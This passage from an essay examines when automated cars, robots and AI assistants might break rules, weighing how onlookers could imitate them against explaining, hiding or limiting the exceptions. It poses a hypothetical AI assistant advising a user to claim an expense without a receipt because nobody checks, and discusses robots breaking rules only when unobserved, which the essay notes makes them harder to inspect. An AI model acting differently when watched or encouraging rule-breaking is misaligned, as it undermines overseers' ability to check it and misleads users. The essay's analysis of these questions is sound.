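A person could also approve each manoeuvre before the car makes it. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren* describes a German plan for a technical supervisor in a control centre to do this. That keeps the decision with a human, though a supervisor who relies on the car's sensors may simply approve every planned manoeuvre.

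The neatest solution is to change the rule for everybody. According to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), the British Highway Code already lets drivers cross double white lines to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe. Neither a car that does this in Britain nor a driver who carefully copies it breaks a rule.

Overtaking a slow cyclist divides opinion more than passing a stopped truck does. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road had double yellow lines, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. The researchers asked what would happen next, so not everyone said what should happen. Several experts thought the car should overtake,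 because following could hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger or make the cyclist nervous. Only one, the sole expert with a legal background, explicitly said it should stay behind.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety must always come first and that a car should obey the law by default. They would allow limited deviations when obeying the law conflicts with values such as comfort or efficiency, provided the car stays fully safe. Comfort is a much weaker reason to break the law than being stuck, so this default is close to judging each case on its merits.

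Imitation may matter more here as well. Drivers meet slow cyclists far more often than broken-down trucks, and a driver farther back may see a robotaxi cross the line without seeing the bicycle. The study covers this only briefly, in its advice that designers account for local driving customs without reinforcing unsafe ones. Someone who takes imitators into account might have the car wait behind the cyclist, even after concluding by the same reasoning that it can pass the truck.

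### An assistant that says an expense rule doesn't matter

Suppose an employer requires a receipt for every expense claim, and an employee has lost the one for a £4 bus fare. He asks an AI assistant what to do, and it tells him to claim the money anyway because nobody checks.

In the formula, n is now one, because only the user is influenced, and R is close to zero because the claim is private. But if a million users ask and the answer makes each ten percentage points more likely to break the rule, it causes 100,000 extra breaches. Raising R from zero to 0.1 adds only about 11,000 more, so the total depends mostly on Δp and on how many people ask.

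In the die-roll experiment, dishonest advice from an AI raised the share of people reporting a six by 11 percentage points when they weren't told its source. That figure can't be used for Δp here because an employer, unlike the researchers, can question a claim and dismiss someone who repeatedly makes false ones. Some people who ask an assistant about a rule have also probably half decided to break it already, which could make them easier to influence or impossible to influence.

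Bad advice may also lead people to break rules the assistant never mentioned. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, found in laboratory and field experiments that seeing someone break one norm can lead people to break others. In the laboratory, the effect was stronger when the norms seemed similar, but it could extend to fairly dissimilar norms if observers first had a chance to break the norm they had seen broken. An employee who has just skipped the receipt rule might then round up his mileage. The formula would miss this unless h included the harm from the other breaches. These participants watched a violation, though, and might react differently to being told that one is acceptable.

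This case is awkward for someone who wants to judge a machine's conduct without counting what other people do in response. A pedestrian who follows a robot acts on something the robot wasn't addressing to him, but the employee asked for advice, and the answer was meant to guide what he does next. Even someone who holds the employee responsible for his claim has to ask whether the advice was good, and can't answer that by looking only at d.

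Judged that way, telling an honest man to claim £4 he really spent does no harm, though telling him that nobody checks doesn't help him. Someone who counts imitators would worry about the other users who ask the same question, some of whom never took the bus. The default would be to explain the rule and suggest asking the finance office. But all three views could accept advising him to submit the claim with a note that the receipt is missing, so that the employer can decide whether to pay.

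The views still differ when asking takes more time than the money is worth. If the finance office needs three forms to approve a £4 exception, the person who judges cases on their merits may tell the employee to go ahead. The person who prefers the default would tell him to fill in the forms or give up the £4, and would have to admit that filling them in wastes an afternoon.

### Explaining the exception

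If people copy a machine because they don't know why it broke a rule, the obvious remedy is to tell them. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) proposes that automated cars use language or signals to explain themselves to pedestrians, cyclists and police officers as well as passengers. In the formula, a clear explanation should lower Δp among people who don't have the same reason to break the rule. It should also lower h if people who still copy the machine learn when it is safe to do so.

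Most tests of explanations have not examined whether a correct explanation stops onlookers from copying the machine. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), for example, tested how mistakes in a car's explanations affect passengers' comfort and reliance on the car. One such mistake would be telling the passenger that the car was braking for a cyclist when it was braking for a pedestrian.

People can also take an explanation as an invitation to act. Jodie Plumert's team at the University of Iowa studied how light signals on automated cars affect people deciding when to cross. In *Iowa researchers say clear, well-timed signals on cars provide safest outcomes*, the team warns carmakers against showing a signal too early, because people will use it to get out in front of the approaching car. Children understood red and green lights naturally but may not always be able to use flashing or moving ones. A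 green light would therefore be an especially bad way for a robot to explain to a six-year-old why it was crossing on red, because the child could take it as a signal to cross.

Explanations given later to officials avoid this problem, but the people who saw the car have left by then and don't hear them. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a carmaker a notice when they see one of its automated vehicles apparently break a traffic law, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

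For machines that talk, it may be better to prevent the misunderstanding than to correct it. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, propose that a robot assess the morality of every possible meaning of an ambiguous order before asking which one the speaker meant. If it is told to break a phone and shouldn't break either woman's, it can say so instead of asking whose. The robot would then avoid accidentally signaling approval, without adding an explanation that people might misread. This approach works only for acts the robot has no good reason to do, so it doesn't help a car that should cross the line.

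### Hiding the exception

A company could instead let its robots cross on red only when nobody is looking, which makes n zero because people can't copy a violation they don't see. The idea has some experimental support, since Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues found in *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* that people complied less with a norm about giving and taking donations after they saw others violate it.

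Companies also lose public support when their vehicles visibly break traffic rules. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes public comments from people who objected to robotaxis running red lights and stop signs or parking in bus stops. One commenter complained that Cruise, a robotaxi company, had included in its annual impact report a photo of its own car running a red light, so the company's candour gave critics material to use against it.

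The main objection is that hidden rule-breaking is harder to control. *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?* argues that inspectors who believe there are few hidden violations search less hard for them, so violations increase. The argument applies where inspectors are rewarded for catching people. A city could plausibly stop checking its delivery robots because they behave perfectly whenever anyone is watching. A company that hides harmless crossings could also hide dangerous ones in the same way.

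Secrecy doesn't reliably protect a norm either. In *When is ignorance bliss?*, Maes and Opp analysed a model in which people break a norm once enough others do. Revealing the true rate of violations sometimes set off a cascade of them, but in other cases it reduced violations and strengthened the norm. If pedestrians imagine that robots run every red light, they might be reassured to learn that robots do so once in a thousand crossings.

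Letting people see that a violation has consequences may work better than hiding the violation. *Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015) distinguishes two reasons why violations spread: people conclude that punishment is less likely or less severe, or they keep a norm only as long as others do. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they couldn't cite it because it had no driver. A motorist who sees police deal with such a car under the new rules has less reason to think nobody enforces the law, but may still think everyone breaks it.

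### Behaving differently near children

Like the Hamburg cyclists, a robot could also wait on red whenever a child is there. Δp and h are probably highest in those cases, and the robot would lose little time if most crossings happen with no child in sight. Nobody seems to have tested this with robots.

The robot would first have to recognise children reliably. If it used the Hamburg study's height limit of 120 centimetres, it would treat many 11-year-olds as adults. It would also miss a girl watching from a bedroom window, or a boy who comes round the corner when the robot is already halfway across. By then, stopping in the road or reversing might be more dangerous than finishing the crossing.

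An older child may notice that robots wait at a red light while he stands beside them but cross on red once he is farther down the street. He could conclude that red lights matter only in front of small children. The Hamburg cyclists' behaviour would have taught him roughly the same thing, so the robots might do no worse than the adults around him. But a parent who wants the robots to teach him to wait would be disappointed.

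The simplest version doesn't require a robot to recognise anyone. A company could make its robots wait at every red light near schools and playgrounds, or everywhere during the day, and let them cross on red only on empty streets at night. This would satisfy most people who count imitators. It would still fail to account for the man behind the parked van if he were out late, and it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a robot should keep the rule whoever is watching. An AI assistant can't use this remedy as easily, because it often has no information about whether the person asking about a rule is 40 or 12.
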